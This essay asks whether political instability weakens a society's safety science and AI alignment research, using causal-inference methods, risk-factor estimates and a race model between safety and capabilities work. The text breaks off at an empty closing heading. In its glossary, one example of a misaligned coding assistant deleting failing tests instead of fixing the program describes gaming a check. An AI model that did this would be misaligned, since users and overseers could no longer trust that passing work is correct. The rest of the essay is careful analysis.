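# Political and institutional instability and a society's capacity for safety-critical science

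## What is being asked and how it can be tested

Economists, historians and political scientists study what political upheaval does to science, including how many researchers leave a country at war, what happens to universities after a purge, and whether unstable states invent less than stable ones. Far fewer have studied the research and testing that keep dangerous technologies safe, such as the inspection of nuclear reactors, the containment of pathogens in laboratories and the evaluation of advanced artificial intelligence. This gap matters because some writers on AI hold that powerful AI systems can be made safe only in a stable society, a claim that is currently disputed.

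### Terms

Political instability disrupts who governs a country or whether its state functions. It includes war, coups, regime crises, fiscal collapse, and polarization severe enough to paralyse government. An everyday example is a parliament that cannot pass a budget, so teachers and tax clerks work for months without pay.

Researchers measure political instability in different ways. Jong-A-Pin (2009), in *On the measurement of political instability and its impact on economic growth*, applied factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, to 25 indicators and found four groups: politically motivated violence, mass civil protest, instability within a regime (such as repeated cabinet collapses) and instability of the regime itself. The World Bank's *Political Stability (PV)* index combines perceptions of how secure a government is from violent or unconstitutional change.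 Its items include armed conflict, terrorism and orderly transfers of power, as well as freedom from torture and arbitrary arrest. Torturing prisoners therefore lowers a country's score even if its government is secure. Because the index has no item on public finances, a peaceful state bankruptcy doesn't directly affect the score.

Institutional instability is rapid change in the leaders, staff, rules, budget or mandate of one body. It can happen even in a very calm country. For example, a town fire department might get three chiefs in two years, each with a new rulebook, while the mayor and council stay the same.

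Safety-critical science is research and testing whose failure could let a dangerous technology cause large harm. Crash-testing cars is a familiar example, and checking whether years of radiation have made a reactor vessel's steel brittle is a more typical one. For AI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists many kinds of such work, including assessment of the risk that people lose control of an AI system, secure testing facilities, and verification that a system works as specified.

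Regulatory capacity is a state's ability to find out about a danger, decide on rules and enforce them. A food inspector has it if she can walk into a restaurant, test the chicken and close the kitchen. Each of these powers is much less useful without the others. Measuring regulatory capacity across countries is difficult. The World Bank's method paper, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025), describes yearly scores for more than 200 economies on regulatory quality and five other dimensions of governance, including political stability, all built from surveys and expert assessments. An expert who has just seen news of a coup may well give that country's regulators a lower score too, whatever the regulators are doing. This could explain part of any correlation between the scores for political stability and regulatory quality.

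Finally, alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. If someone asks an AI assistant to fix a program that fails its tests, an aligned assistant repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. Research that makes the assistant a better programmer but no more faithful to the request is capabilities research. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines alignment more broadly, covering the intentions, values and norms of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

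### Three questions that need separate answers

Does instability reduce science? Researchers can get some grip on this by counting papers, patents, scientists and grants before and after an upheaval.

One question is whether instability reduces safety science in particular. Safety work could easily fare worse than the average field because its results are mostly invisible, it has few private buyers, and a government short of money can halve an inspectorate without voters noticing for years. It could also fare better, since reactors need monitoring whoever is in power and a government at war may protect its weapons laboratories more than other research. Reasoning alone cannot settle which effect is larger. Almost all of the measured evidence concerns science in general, so applying it to reactor safety or alignment is extrapolation.

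Does instability reduce a state's power to act on what the science finds? Suppose engineers discover that the foundations of a dam are weakening. An official has to read their report, have the legal power to order the reservoir lowered, and be obeyed. A civil war could leave the engineers and their instruments unharmed but leave no official able to do this. Acting is even harder when the science is young, because policymakers then face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may write useless rules, and if they wait for strong evidence, they may allow serious harm.

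Any combination of these answers is possible. A country might lose a tenth of its scientific output and keep its nuclear inspectorate intact, or it might publish more than ever while its regulators lose the power to close any facility.

### How a shock could do harm

Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, identify three ways war harms science: the loss of scientists and their skills and knowledge (human capital), the destruction of buildings and equipment (physical capital), and reduced international cooperation. Money and legal authority also belong on this list.

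During instability, scientists emigrate, join the army or die, but they also move to safer towns far from their laboratories, take better-paid jobs outside research, or stay in their posts and work badly under stress. When senior researchers leave or die, students lose the people who would have trained them, so the damage can appear years after the shock. Safety work may be especially vulnerable because much of what an experienced reactor inspector knows about a particular plant was never written down.

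Shelling damages equipment, and power cuts interrupt experiments and computers. When foreign contact is lost, visits and conferences are cancelled and joint projects stop. Safety bodies may also receive warnings from accidents elsewhere late or not at all.

Funding acts partly through the other channels. Scientists leave when research salaries fall behind prices, and instruments decay when maintenance budgets vanish, so it is hard to tell afterwards which channel caused the damage. Some shocks increase funding, as when a government at war pays for research it thinks will help it win.

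Of the channels through which instability can affect science, authority to test and publish is the most specific to safety research. A university chemist needs a laboratory and a salary, but a safety scientist often also needs the right to enter a site or a developer's permission to examine an unreleased product, and then the freedom to publish an unwelcome result. A new minister can quickly withdraw all of that, even if the scientists keep their jobs and their equipment still works.

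### Why cause is hard to establish

A simple comparison would almost certainly show less science in unstable countries than in stable ones, but that would be little evidence that instability harms science, because poverty would produce the same pattern even if coups did no harm. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, examined 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that poverty raised the probability of a coup. Poor countries also have less to spend on laboratories.

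AI progress could also cause political instability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out ways to strengthen society against risks that include AI-enabled cyberattacks, manipulation of opinion and disruption of labour markets, and each of those could unsettle a country's politics. If researchers find that countries with troubled politics also have troubled AI safety programmes, fast AI progress might have caused both.

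Timing is another problem, because coups and wars seldom come without warning. Scientists who see one coming may leave a year ahead, and a study that takes the day of the coup as its starting point will then treat the depleted staff as normal.

### Designs that help

Nobody can observe the counterfactual, what would have happened without the political shock, so researchers have to estimate it. Medical researchers can do this by assigning patients to treatment at random, but coups can't be assigned that way. Researchers instead look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects some people or places and not others. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes one in which New Jersey raised its minimum hourly wage from $4.25 to $5.05 and neighbouring Pennsylvania made no increase. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger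 compared employment in fast-food restaurants on the two sides of the border.

In a hypothetical example, three countries, Arvania, Belmark and Corland, run reactor-safety laboratories that publish test reports. Arvania has a coup, and the other two remain politically stable.

| Country | Reports a year before the coup | Reports a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvania (coup) | 100 | 90 | −10 |
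| Belmark | 80 | 92 | +12 |
| Corland | 130 | 137 | +7 |

Looking at Arvania alone suggests that the coup reduced its output by 10 reports a year, but this ignores whatever else changed over those years. Comparing Arvania with Belmark after the coup suggests a reduction of 2, but this ignores how far ahead Arvania started. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by comparing how much each one's output changed. Arvania's fell by 10 while Belmark's rose by 12, so the estimated reduction is 22 reports a year.

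The method assumes that without the coup, Arvania would have gained the same 12 reports as Belmark. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and it is the weak point because nobody can check it directly. Researchers look at whether the two countries moved together in earlier years, which is reassuring when true but doesn't prove the assumption. The result also depends on the choice of scale. If Arvania would have matched Belmark's 15% growth instead, it would have reached 115 reports, and the loss is 25. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call the method arguably the most popular of its kind, and describe practice beyond the simple case of two groups and two periods as sometimes ad hoc. Upheavals rarely fit that simple case, since coups happen in different countries in different years. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending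 in Difference-in-Differences?*, list variation in timing and failures of parallel trends among the main problems that recent methods try to handle.

Corland could have served as the comparison instead of Belmark. Often no single country makes a good comparison, as Abadie (2020) points out in *Using Synthetic Controls*, and researchers who pick one informally can pick the one that supports their thesis. The synthetic control method instead calculates a weighted average of the unaffected countries that resembles the affected country before the shock. The weights are fixed, cannot be negative and add up to one. In the invented case, 60% Belmark and 40% Corland gives 48 + 52 = 100 reports before the coup, the same as Arvania. After the coup, the same mixture gives 55.2 + 54.8 = 110. Arvania produced 90, so the estimated loss is 20. A real application matches many years and many characteristics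 at once. Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003), in *The Economic Costs of Conflict*, first used the method on a case of political violence, comparing the Basque Country, which had suffered terrorism, with a synthetic region without terrorism.

Both designs fail if the shock also affects the comparison countries. The Tax Policy Center, an American research group, lists the absence of such effects among the conditions for synthetic control. This is a serious worry for wars and coups because refugees cross borders. Suppose that 5 of Belmark's 92 reports came from engineers who had fled Arvania. Without them Belmark would have gained 7, and difference-in-differences would put the loss at 17 instead of 22. With only a few countries, the estimated loss could also be due to chance. One check is to repeat the calculation as if the coup had struck Corland. If that also shows a loss of 20 reports, the real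 estimate is weak evidence that the coup had an effect.

Even a well-run natural experiment can measure an effect only for the people whose behaviour it changed. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 prize in economics with Card, showed this for programmes that people can choose whether to join. Studies of shocks have a similar limit. A study of cuts to government grants is informative about laboratories that depended on those grants, but much less so about a company that pays for its own safety team.

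### Units

Many studies report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. Suppose the laboratories in a group publish an average of 20 reports a year each, with a standard deviation of 5. If the values follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of the laboratories publish between 15 and 25. A laboratory that falls from 20 reports to 17.5 has dropped by half a standard deviation, from the middle of the group to about 31st from the bottom out of 100. The unit is useful for measures such as a stability index, whose points have no meaning by themselves. But the size of an effect in standard deviations depends on the group. If the standard deviation were 2, the same loss of 2.5 reports would be 1.25 standard deviations, so two studies can report very different effects for the same loss.

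Percentages and percentage points are also easily confused. If the share of a country's scientists who work on safety falls from 10% to 8%, it has fallen by two percentage points, or by 20%.

### What papers and patents leave out

Researchers mostly measure science by counting patents and published papers, sometimes weighting papers by how often other papers cite them. They use these measures mainly because both are available for many countries over many decades.

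Papers appear long after the work behind them, so a count taken soon after a shock partly reflects research from before it. Ganguli and Waldinger say that early figures for Ukraine probably understate the harm for this reason, but may also overstate it because the database they used, the Web of Science, was still adding papers from 2022 in May 2023. Affiliation data can also miss emigration, because a scientist who flees abroad but keeps signing papers with the old university's name appears never to have left. Patents also lag behind the research, and they cover only what someone thought worth paying to protect.

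Counts of papers and patents miss more of safety work than of other research. An inspection that finds nothing wrong seldom becomes a paper, and a decision to keep a reactor shut hardly ever leads to a patent. Some of the most important work is secret. A regulator could stop doing half its tests and publish more, because its scientists would have more free time.

The largest omission from the evidence is the accidents that were prevented, although preventing them is the purpose of the work. Suppose a country has ten plants, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident every year, and a political crisis doubles the risk. Over the next ten years, the country would still have about an 82% chance of no accident, compared with 90% without the crisis. An observer who looked only at accidents would most likely conclude that nothing had changed.

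Researchers therefore rely on earlier signs, such as vacancies, overdue inspections and reports of near misses. Near-miss reports are hard to interpret, because a rise can mean that a plant has become more dangerous or that its staff have become more willing to report them. For AI, even these records are sparse. Systematic data on how common and severe AI-related harms are remain limited for most risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and results on standard tests do not reliably predict how much risk a system poses in use.

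## The argument that alignment needs a stable society

Someone who thinks that AI will be safe only if politics is stable could argue as follows:

1. Alignment needs years of cumulative work, in which researchers build on what earlier researchers found.
2. That work depends on people, money and institutions, and political instability damages them.
3. Dangerous AI will not wait. Companies and governments will keep making AI systems more powerful whether or not alignment research keeps up.
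4. So stability now is a precondition for solving alignment in time.

Evidence could show any of the argument's premises to be false. The claim about damage has the most evidence behind it, because many countries have already lost scientists to wars and purges. The claim that alignment needs years of work is a forecast. A breakthrough might cut the years to months, and society would then need to stay stable for only a short time.

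*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) disputes the assumption that researchers can finish aligning AI. It treats alignment as an important way to control risk but not a complete technical solution, partly because rare failures add up when people use AI systems on a huge scale. Even perfect alignment with one company's goals, for example, might leave severe risks to everyone else. If this is right, the argument for stability needs revising but still holds. Political disorder would matter indefinitely, and political institutions would have to do part of the safety work.

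Recent history gives some support to the claim that the development of dangerous AI will not pause. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024, the philosopher Toby Ord described how a race between a few AI laboratories became in 2023 a race between the largest companies on Earth, which he expected to lead to cutting corners on safety. But this race took place in countries that were mostly at peace, so it doesn't show how a war or a coup would affect AI development. A war that closed safety teams might also cut off the chips and electricity that AI companies need. The argument therefore depends on whether disruption slows safety work more than it slows AI development.

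Even if all of these claims are true, they do not establish the conclusion. An instrumental precondition is something people need to reach a goal, whatever its value in itself. A risk factor raises the chance of a catastrophe but is not itself a catastrophe. A student with flu will probably do worse in an exam but may still pass, so good health is not a precondition for passing. Similarly, damage to alignment research makes instability a risk factor, but showing that stability is a precondition requires evidence that an unstable society could not solve alignment, or would almost never do so. It is also unclear from the argument which society has to be stable. If researchers in one country publish their methods, developers in another can use them even after the first country has collapsed.

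### Instability as a risk factor

Ord gave the idea of a risk factor a precise form in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The book is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The size of a risk factor is a difference between two probabilities:

size of the factor = risk at its present level − risk at its lowest possible level

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a war between great powers this century, and the risk of an existential catastrophe is 10% without such a war and 15% with one. The total risk is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%, one percentage point higher than if there were no chance of war. These numbers are invented, but Toby Ord's estimate is similar. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the total risk this century at one in six and guessed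 that removing great-power war would cut it by about a tenth, or 1.7 points. That would make war a larger contributor than asteroids and volcanoes combined.

The formula measures the effect of removing a factor completely, which nobody can do. In the invented example, a peace campaign that lowered the chance of war from 20% to 19% would lower the total risk by 0.05 percentage points. Factors can also overlap, so their effects need not add up to the total risk. If a catastrophe could happen only when a war and a paralysed government coincided, removing either would remove all of the risk, and each would seem to account for 100% of it.

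Ord called his own idea dangerous because almost anything people value, such as better education, probably has some effect on existential risk, so people who care about the subject might drift into generic work that millions of others already do. For AI, the hardest number to estimate is the increase in risk from instability. The five percentage points in the example were an assumption.

Instability could widen that gap even if it left laboratories unharmed, because it could stop governments from acting. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how polarized voters might elect representatives who are unwilling to compromise, so that legislatures struggle to pass laws on pressing problems, including existential risks. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, he expected an obvious danger to bring people together anyway, but after the Covid-19 pandemic he concluded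 that such unity lasts only a few months before people divide along the old lines. A single pandemic is limited evidence, but it was a real test of his expectation, which mostly proved wrong.

### A model of great-power war

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, which Stephen Clare posted as poppinfresh (2022), is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on a political risk factor. It considers the United States, China, India and Russia, and traces how conflict between them could lead to an existential catastrophe. Clare estimated a 35% chance of a serious direct war between great powers by 2100 and a 10% chance of one that kills more people than the Second World War. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to such a war at between 1% and 2%.

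More than 99% of that risk came from weapons that do not exist yet. Clare thought it more likely than not that great powers would develop such weapons. If a war broke out, he estimated a 30% to 70% chance that someone would use them, and a 0.5% to 25% chance that their use would cause an existential catastrophe. Assuming a 50% chance that the weapons are developed, these ranges imply that a war would carry a 0.075% to 8.75% risk of existential catastrophe from them, a more than hundredfold spread. Clare warned that many of his estimates could change by a factor of ten, and reported that several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model, partly because it leaves out feedback between new weapons and political tension.

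Clare's estimates of the chance of a great-power war also changed. The forum post *Can a war cause human extinction?*, which disputes his figure for a war that wipes out humanity, quotes his later estimate of 45% this century. His still later profile for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, *Great power conflict*, gives a one-in-three chance before 2050. At a constant yearly risk, that would mean about 65% by 2100, nearly double his first figure.

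Clare's model leaves out the pathway most relevant to alignment, the effects of international tension without war. Tension can make it harder for countries to cooperate against other dangers and push them to develop risky technologies faster. Clare thought it could also help, because rival countries might try different policies, so that they would not all make the same mistake at once, and might invest more in defences. He was too uncertain about the overall effect to give a useful number, so his 1% to 2% estimate does not include how a hostile world would affect AI safety. The estimate is also of little use for judging instability within one country, because he modelled wars between great powers.

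The 80,000 Hours profile is more definite about tension, and calls it an existential risk factor. It suggests that tense relations could lead countries to neglect safety in order to develop technology faster. Its examples of failed cooperation are from 2022, when China withdrew from climate talks with the United States over Taiwan and, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the treaty banning biological weapons. These cases show that political disputes can disrupt safety negotiations, but not how much danger resulted or whether the talks would otherwise have succeeded.

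### The case about the United States

If most alignment research happens in one country, instability there matters far more than instability elsewhere. *Destabilization of the United States* (2024), a long forum post, applies this argument to the United States. It began as a 2022 entry to a competition run by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and the extended version appeared within a day of an assassination attempt on Donald Trump. The post addresses effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. It uses "destabilization" to mean mainly an authoritarian regime or a civil conflict.

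The forecast starts from polarization. News companies and social media earn money by holding people's attention, and American party primaries reward politicians who appeal to the most partisan voters. The author thinks that if anything were going to reverse the trend, it would have appeared after the storming of the Capitol on January 6, 2021. He or she puts the chance of destabilization within ten years at 60% and considers 15% the lowest reasonable estimate.

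It also cites the political scientist Barbara Walter, who drew on a model that puts the risk of civil conflict at 4% a year, or about 34% over ten years, in countries that are part democracy and part autocracy and where ethnic groups are mobilizing politically. But the author doubts that this model fits the United States. Other ratings class it as a full democracy, and Walter conceded that the part-democracy category may stand for weak government, which the United States does not have.

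Instability in the United States would threaten AI safety work because the country has the leading centres of safety research and policy. In one admittedly speculative scenario, San Francisco becomes a target for a hostile regime or for fighters who cut its supply lines. An authoritarian government might also develop AI recklessly to suppress its population, ignoring experts who warned about safety. Funding is vulnerable too, because most of the money pledged to effective altruism depended on a few American fortunes. One belonged to Dustin Moskovitz, who held an estimated 2% of Meta, and a regime that wanted to control public debate might cripple the company.

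The post also named Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which vanished in November 2022 when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The post is right that the funding was fragile, but a company's failure exposed this, without any political upheaval. Nuclear policy is another case where safety work lost funding in a stable country. According to Ord's 2024 talk, the MacArthur Foundation had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, then left the field, and experts had to find other careers.

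Of the author's other doubts, the greatest is that many very intelligent people reach different conclusions. Another is that Americans who talk of political violence may never act on it, since millions said the 2020 election was stolen but only thousands came to Washington on January 6. The author also has very low confidence in most of the proposed remedies, and considers the effect on climate change, rather than on AI, the most significant part of the danger.

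The claim that the problem is neglected is also shaky. By the author's rough calculation, Americans spend $278 on the culture war for every $1 spent on reducing polarization. But a note added in 2024 cites a projection of $6 billion in institutional giving to support democracy over 2021 and 2022. The forecast would also be hard to score, because destabilization includes a large increase in minority rule, which has no agreed measure.

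### Whether a precondition is a priority

Even if alignment did depend on a stable society, it wouldn't follow that people worried about AI should work on stability. Alignment research would stop if harvests failed everywhere, but that isn't a reason for alignment researchers to take up farming, because farmers already grow enough food and one more would make almost no difference.

This objection came up in a 2026 discussion among effective altruists. In *Half the World Is Trying to Promote Democracy; Shouldn’t EAs Help Animals?*, Alene worried that people were leaving neglected causes for one that half of American society already seemed to be working on. A commenter, Matrice, replied that democracy serves many causes at once, because nobody could do much about poverty, factory farming or existential risk if every world power became a repressive autocracy. Tobias Häberli answered that food,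 water and the internet are also preconditions for doing good, and that being a precondition doesn't by itself make something a priority.

Häberli judged the preservation of democracy by three standards that effective altruists often use. He rated it high on importance, because losing democracy would be very bad, but very low on neglectedness, because so many people already work on it. He rated its tractability, or how much progress extra work would bring, as somewhat low, since people have looked for ways to stabilize democracies for centuries. But he allowed that preserving American democracy is a narrower cause that may be easier to influence at the moment, and he expects companies to build most AI in the United States.

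Another commenter, Evelyn, thought the present risk of democratic collapse was severe enough to come first, even though the field is crowded. Häberli expected the probability of losing democracy to be relatively small, though he was unsure. *Destabilization of the United States* puts the risk for that country at 15% or more within ten years. Much of the dispute over priorities is about this probability. The rest is about whether extra effort would lower it, and Häberli and the post largely agree that progress would be hard.

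### Broad and targeted work

Protecting political stability is what philosophers call broad work, which could help with many future problems by many routes. Targeted work, such as funding alignment research, aims at one specific problem. In *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) asked whether it is better to prepare for specific challenges or to strengthen humanity's ability to handle whatever comes, and described his thoughts as preliminary.

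His best-known example, quoted in EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, imagines a person in 1500 who reads a novel about telephones and wants people in the future to have them. Drawing telephone designs would be useless, because nobody then knew how a telephone could work. Becoming a teacher, or fighting political and religious threats to science, would have helped more. The same page reports Ord's answer that most existential risk now comes from technologies invented since the middle of the twentieth century, so people can work on the dangers directly. He also observed that broad work already gets tens of thousands of times more funding. Ord's answer seems right for AI, because engineers can already test the systems that worry them.

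It is hard to compare the value of funding alignment research with the value of funding political stability. A donor who pays for alignment researchers can at least read what they publish, but one who pays for voting reform has to estimate how much the reform would reduce polarization, how much that would lower the chance of collapse, how much alignment research a collapse would destroy, and how much that research lowers the risk from AI. These estimates are multiplied together, so if each is three times too high, the result is 81 times too high.

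Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, think that at least some of this indirect work deserves higher priority, such as improving forecasting and strengthening health systems in poor countries. But they expect extra effort to achieve little in areas where governments and charities already do a great deal. They are also very uncertain about attempts to improve political institutions permanently, since any estimate there rests on subjective probabilities. One worry is that nobody knows how to make institutional improvements last for the very long term. This matters less for alignment if the dangerous period is a few decades, because stability has to last only that long.

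If instability harms alignment research by taking away its people and money, donors could protect the research itself, for instance by funding teams in several countries or by paying for many years in advance. This would be cheaper than stabilizing a whole country, and it would help even if efforts to prevent a political crisis failed. But it would not help a government that had lost the ability to act on the results.

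### Stability that lasts too long

Political stability does not always lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, so it is not always what EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls a security factor. A tyranny that lasted forever would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose its chance of a better future. Greaves and Tarsney mention that a world of liberal democracies and a world of totalitarian surveillance states might both be stable in the long run.

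Clare included the danger of permanent totalitarian rule, often called lock-in, in his model of great-power war. He gave a 1% chance that a war would lead to a global totalitarian takeover and a 1% chance that such a regime would then be permanent, or one in 10,000 per war. He also pointed to the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that the main technological danger is anything that solves a dictatorship's problem of succession. AI might do that, since a ruler that is a computer program need not die. Clare's estimate covers only tyrannies that follow a great-power war, not those that arise in a peaceful country.

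Avoiding disruption can also conflict with avoiding tyranny. Clare's example is the period before the Second World War. If the rise of fascism was inevitable, more military spending by Britain and the United States seems good in the long run because it made Hitler's defeat more likely, even if it also made war more likely.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a democracy can be stable while replacing its governments through scheduled elections. But a secure dictatorship can be stable too, so they have to argue that alignment needs a society that is both stable and free enough for scientists to report bad news.

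Solving alignment would not remove the danger either, because a dictatorship whose AI systems were aligned with its rulers would have censors and police that never disobeyed an order.

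## Whether disruption slows AI safety more than AI itself

A civil war that halved the number of alignment researchers might also halve the number of people making AI more powerful. A shock that slows both kinds of work can make AI more dangerous, make it less dangerous or make no difference, depending on which comes first, reliable methods for keeping dangerous AI safe or the dangerous AI itself.

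### The race

Suppose safety researchers need 10 more years at their present pace, and dangerous AI is 12 years away. Without a shock, they finish two years early. If a shock permanently cuts safety work by 30%, they make only 0.7 years' worth of progress each year, so the work takes about 14.3 years (10 ÷ 0.7). The table applies the same calculation to other shocks.

| Cut to safety work | Cut to capabilities research | Safety ready after | Dangerous AI after | Safety ready in time? |
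|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 10 years | 12 years | yes, by 2 years |
| 30% | 10% | 14.3 years | 13.3 years | no, a year late |
| 10% | 30% | 11.1 years | 17.1 years | yes, by 6 years |
| 20% | 20% | 12.5 years | 15 years | yes, by 2.5 years |

Equal cuts to both fields don't change which finishes first, and they lengthen safety's lead because everything takes 25% longer. Capabilities research finishes first only if a shock slows safety work noticeably more. With these numbers, if capabilities research loses 10% of its pace, safety work can lose up to 25% and still finish first.

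The starting positions matter too. If safety needed 12 years and dangerous AI were 10 years away, safety would come too late even without disruption, and slowing both equally wouldn't change that. Only a shock that slowed capabilities research more could put safety ahead. For example, cutting the pace of safety research by 10% and capabilities research by 30% would lengthen the timelines to 13.3 and 14.3 years, respectively. People who think alignment research is already losing the race therefore have less reason to fear that upheaval will make it lose, whatever other harm it does.

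This assumes the cuts are permanent, but many crises end. If cuts of 30% to safety and 10% to capabilities lasted five years, safety research would lose a year and a half of progress and capabilities research half a year. Safety would still finish first, after 11.5 years, and capabilities after 12.5. The crisis would have to last more than ten years to reverse the order, unless it did damage that continued after it ended.

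### A rival that the shock does not reach

Now suppose that a rival country unaffected by the shock will also build dangerous AI in 12 years. Slower AI development at home no longer gives safety work more time, so any cut to safety work reduces its margin. Safety work can lose at most a sixth of its pace and still finish in time. The equal cuts of 20%, which were harmless before, now make it half a year late.

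The deadline may not be completely fixed, because a rival that copies the leading country's methods or buys its chips would slow down too. Safety researchers in unaffected countries could continue their research, but it would help only if the rival's developers used it.

The deadline for today's AI companies could be short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, a crisis that shut down the leading country's AI industry would delay dangerous AI by about a year.

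Gan calculates how much safety research would fit into that time. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. Building AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take another 18 months at full speed, and the rival allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. If researchers had learned nothing about safety by then, the monthly risk of losing control of AI would be 57 times a ceiling of roughly 1%. They would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power on safety research, so the research would take at least 17.2 months.

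Safety research could therefore be up to 43% less productive than the scenario assumes and still, in principle, finish within 30 months. A larger loss would make the task impossible, whatever regulators did. The real margin is smaller because the company also needs computing power to develop its AI. Gan proposes that the company do safety research first and then repeat its original development path. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a one-year delay it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. This plan requires safety research to be up to 21% more productive than the minimum, which leaves room for a loss of roughly 30%. It would also fail if a war stopped the supply of new chips, because it relies on computing power continuing to grow during the delay.

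The numbers are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. A year's delay is worth very little if that protection is small.

### Work that has to be done in sequence

These sums treat a year of safety work and a year of capabilities research as the same kind of thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) that they differ. FAI stands for "friendly AI", roughly what people now call aligned AI. Yudkowsky thought that friendly AI needed a chain of insights, each building on the one before, above all a theory of how an AI system could improve itself without losing its original goals. Developers of unsafe AI could combine many pieces that separate teams had made at the same time, and would gain more from computing power.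 Economic growth pays for more researchers and computers, so he expected it to speed up unsafe AI more than friendly AI. He preferred a world in which unsafe AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035. He asked whether a well-meaning person should avoid chances to speed up the economy, but he didn't propose slowing it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that safety work takes 10 years and capabilities research takes 12. Of the safety work, 6 years are steps that must follow one another, while more people could share the other 4 years and all 12 years of capabilities research. If both workforces double, safety takes 6 + 2 = 8 years and dangerous AI takes 6, so dangerous AI arrives first. If both halve, safety takes 6 + 8 = 14 years and dangerous AI takes 24. On Yudkowsky's assumptions, a crisis that drove half of all AI researchers out of the field would help safety a great deal.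 But a crisis that interrupted the sequence of insights, for instance by scattering the one team that understood it, would do damage that hiring more people later could not repair.

The researcher Katja Grace replied that growth should have the opposite effect. If the economy grows but the population does not, each person gets more done in a working life, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have divided up. Self-driving cars, for example, would free researchers' travel time for thinking. Growth would then favour the work that is hardest to divide. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had probably got the direction of this effect wrong, if the rest of the argument held.

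Grace's point is convincing for growth that makes people more productive. It implies that a crisis that takes up researchers' time with power cuts, paperwork and second jobs would hurt safety most. However, AI developers have also gained a great deal from more hardware. Gan cites an estimate that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, far faster than any economy has grown. This fits Yudkowsky's argument about raw computing power better than his argument about sequence.

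Another commenter, Wei Dai, supported Yudkowsky with different numbers. Suppose unsafe AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while safe AI needs 2,000 units and gets 1 a year. In a stagnant economy, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If the economy and both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. In both cases safety researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units by then, so slower growth helps only by leaving more time for something else to change the odds. Yudkowsky suggested the effective altruism movement, which was growing faster than the economy and might bring in people to work on safety. A political crisis that also broke up the movement would not provide this benefit.

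### How likely the 2013 argument is

Christiano's comment lists five claims that he thought Yudkowsky's argument needed:

- Whether AI is friendly matters more to future welfare than anything else.
- AI will arrive quite soon, and relevant work is already under way.
- The result depends mainly on whether researchers have a theory of how to keep an AI system's goals stable.
- What makes that theory hard, compared with building unsafe AI, is that the work must be done in sequence.
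- A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how much AI work happens in parallel.

Christiano gave none of these claims more than a 50% chance, and put the chance that all five were true below 1%. Five independent claims at 50% each would give about 3%, so he must have put some of them below 50%. He also thought that the effect would be tiny even if all five were true, and that growth would do far more good by reducing the total risk of war before any important technology arrives.

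Yudkowsky answered that people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Before the moon landing, a sceptic could have listed many supposedly necessary steps, including some that turned out to be unnecessary, and left out the alternative routes. Yudkowsky thought the date of AI's arrival was irrelevant, merged the two claims about theory and sequence, and gave the remaining claims odds of between 2:1 and 10:1. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives a chance of between a half and two-thirds, at least fifty times Christiano's figure. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was describing one specific path to disaster, and that the alternative was everything else that might happen.

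The claim that AI would come soon looks much stronger than it did in 2013, but the claim that safety research depends more on sequential work looks weaker. Safety research now includes a lot of testing and monitoring that separate teams can do at the same time. Measuring how much each field speeds up when it gains people or computers would test the second claim directly. Gan's model assumes an asymmetry like Yudkowsky's rather than showing that it exists. In the model, quadrupling the computing power used for capabilities research doubles its speed, while safety research speeds up only if it gets a larger share of the total computing power.

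AI systems that do research could help either safety or capabilities research more. A company can run many copies at once, which favours work that is easy to divide, but a single copy may also get through a chain of steps faster than a person, which would help work that has to be done in sequence. According to Gan, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that recent AI models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research. That would favour safety only if capabilities research had gained less.

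### Shocks that change what people work on

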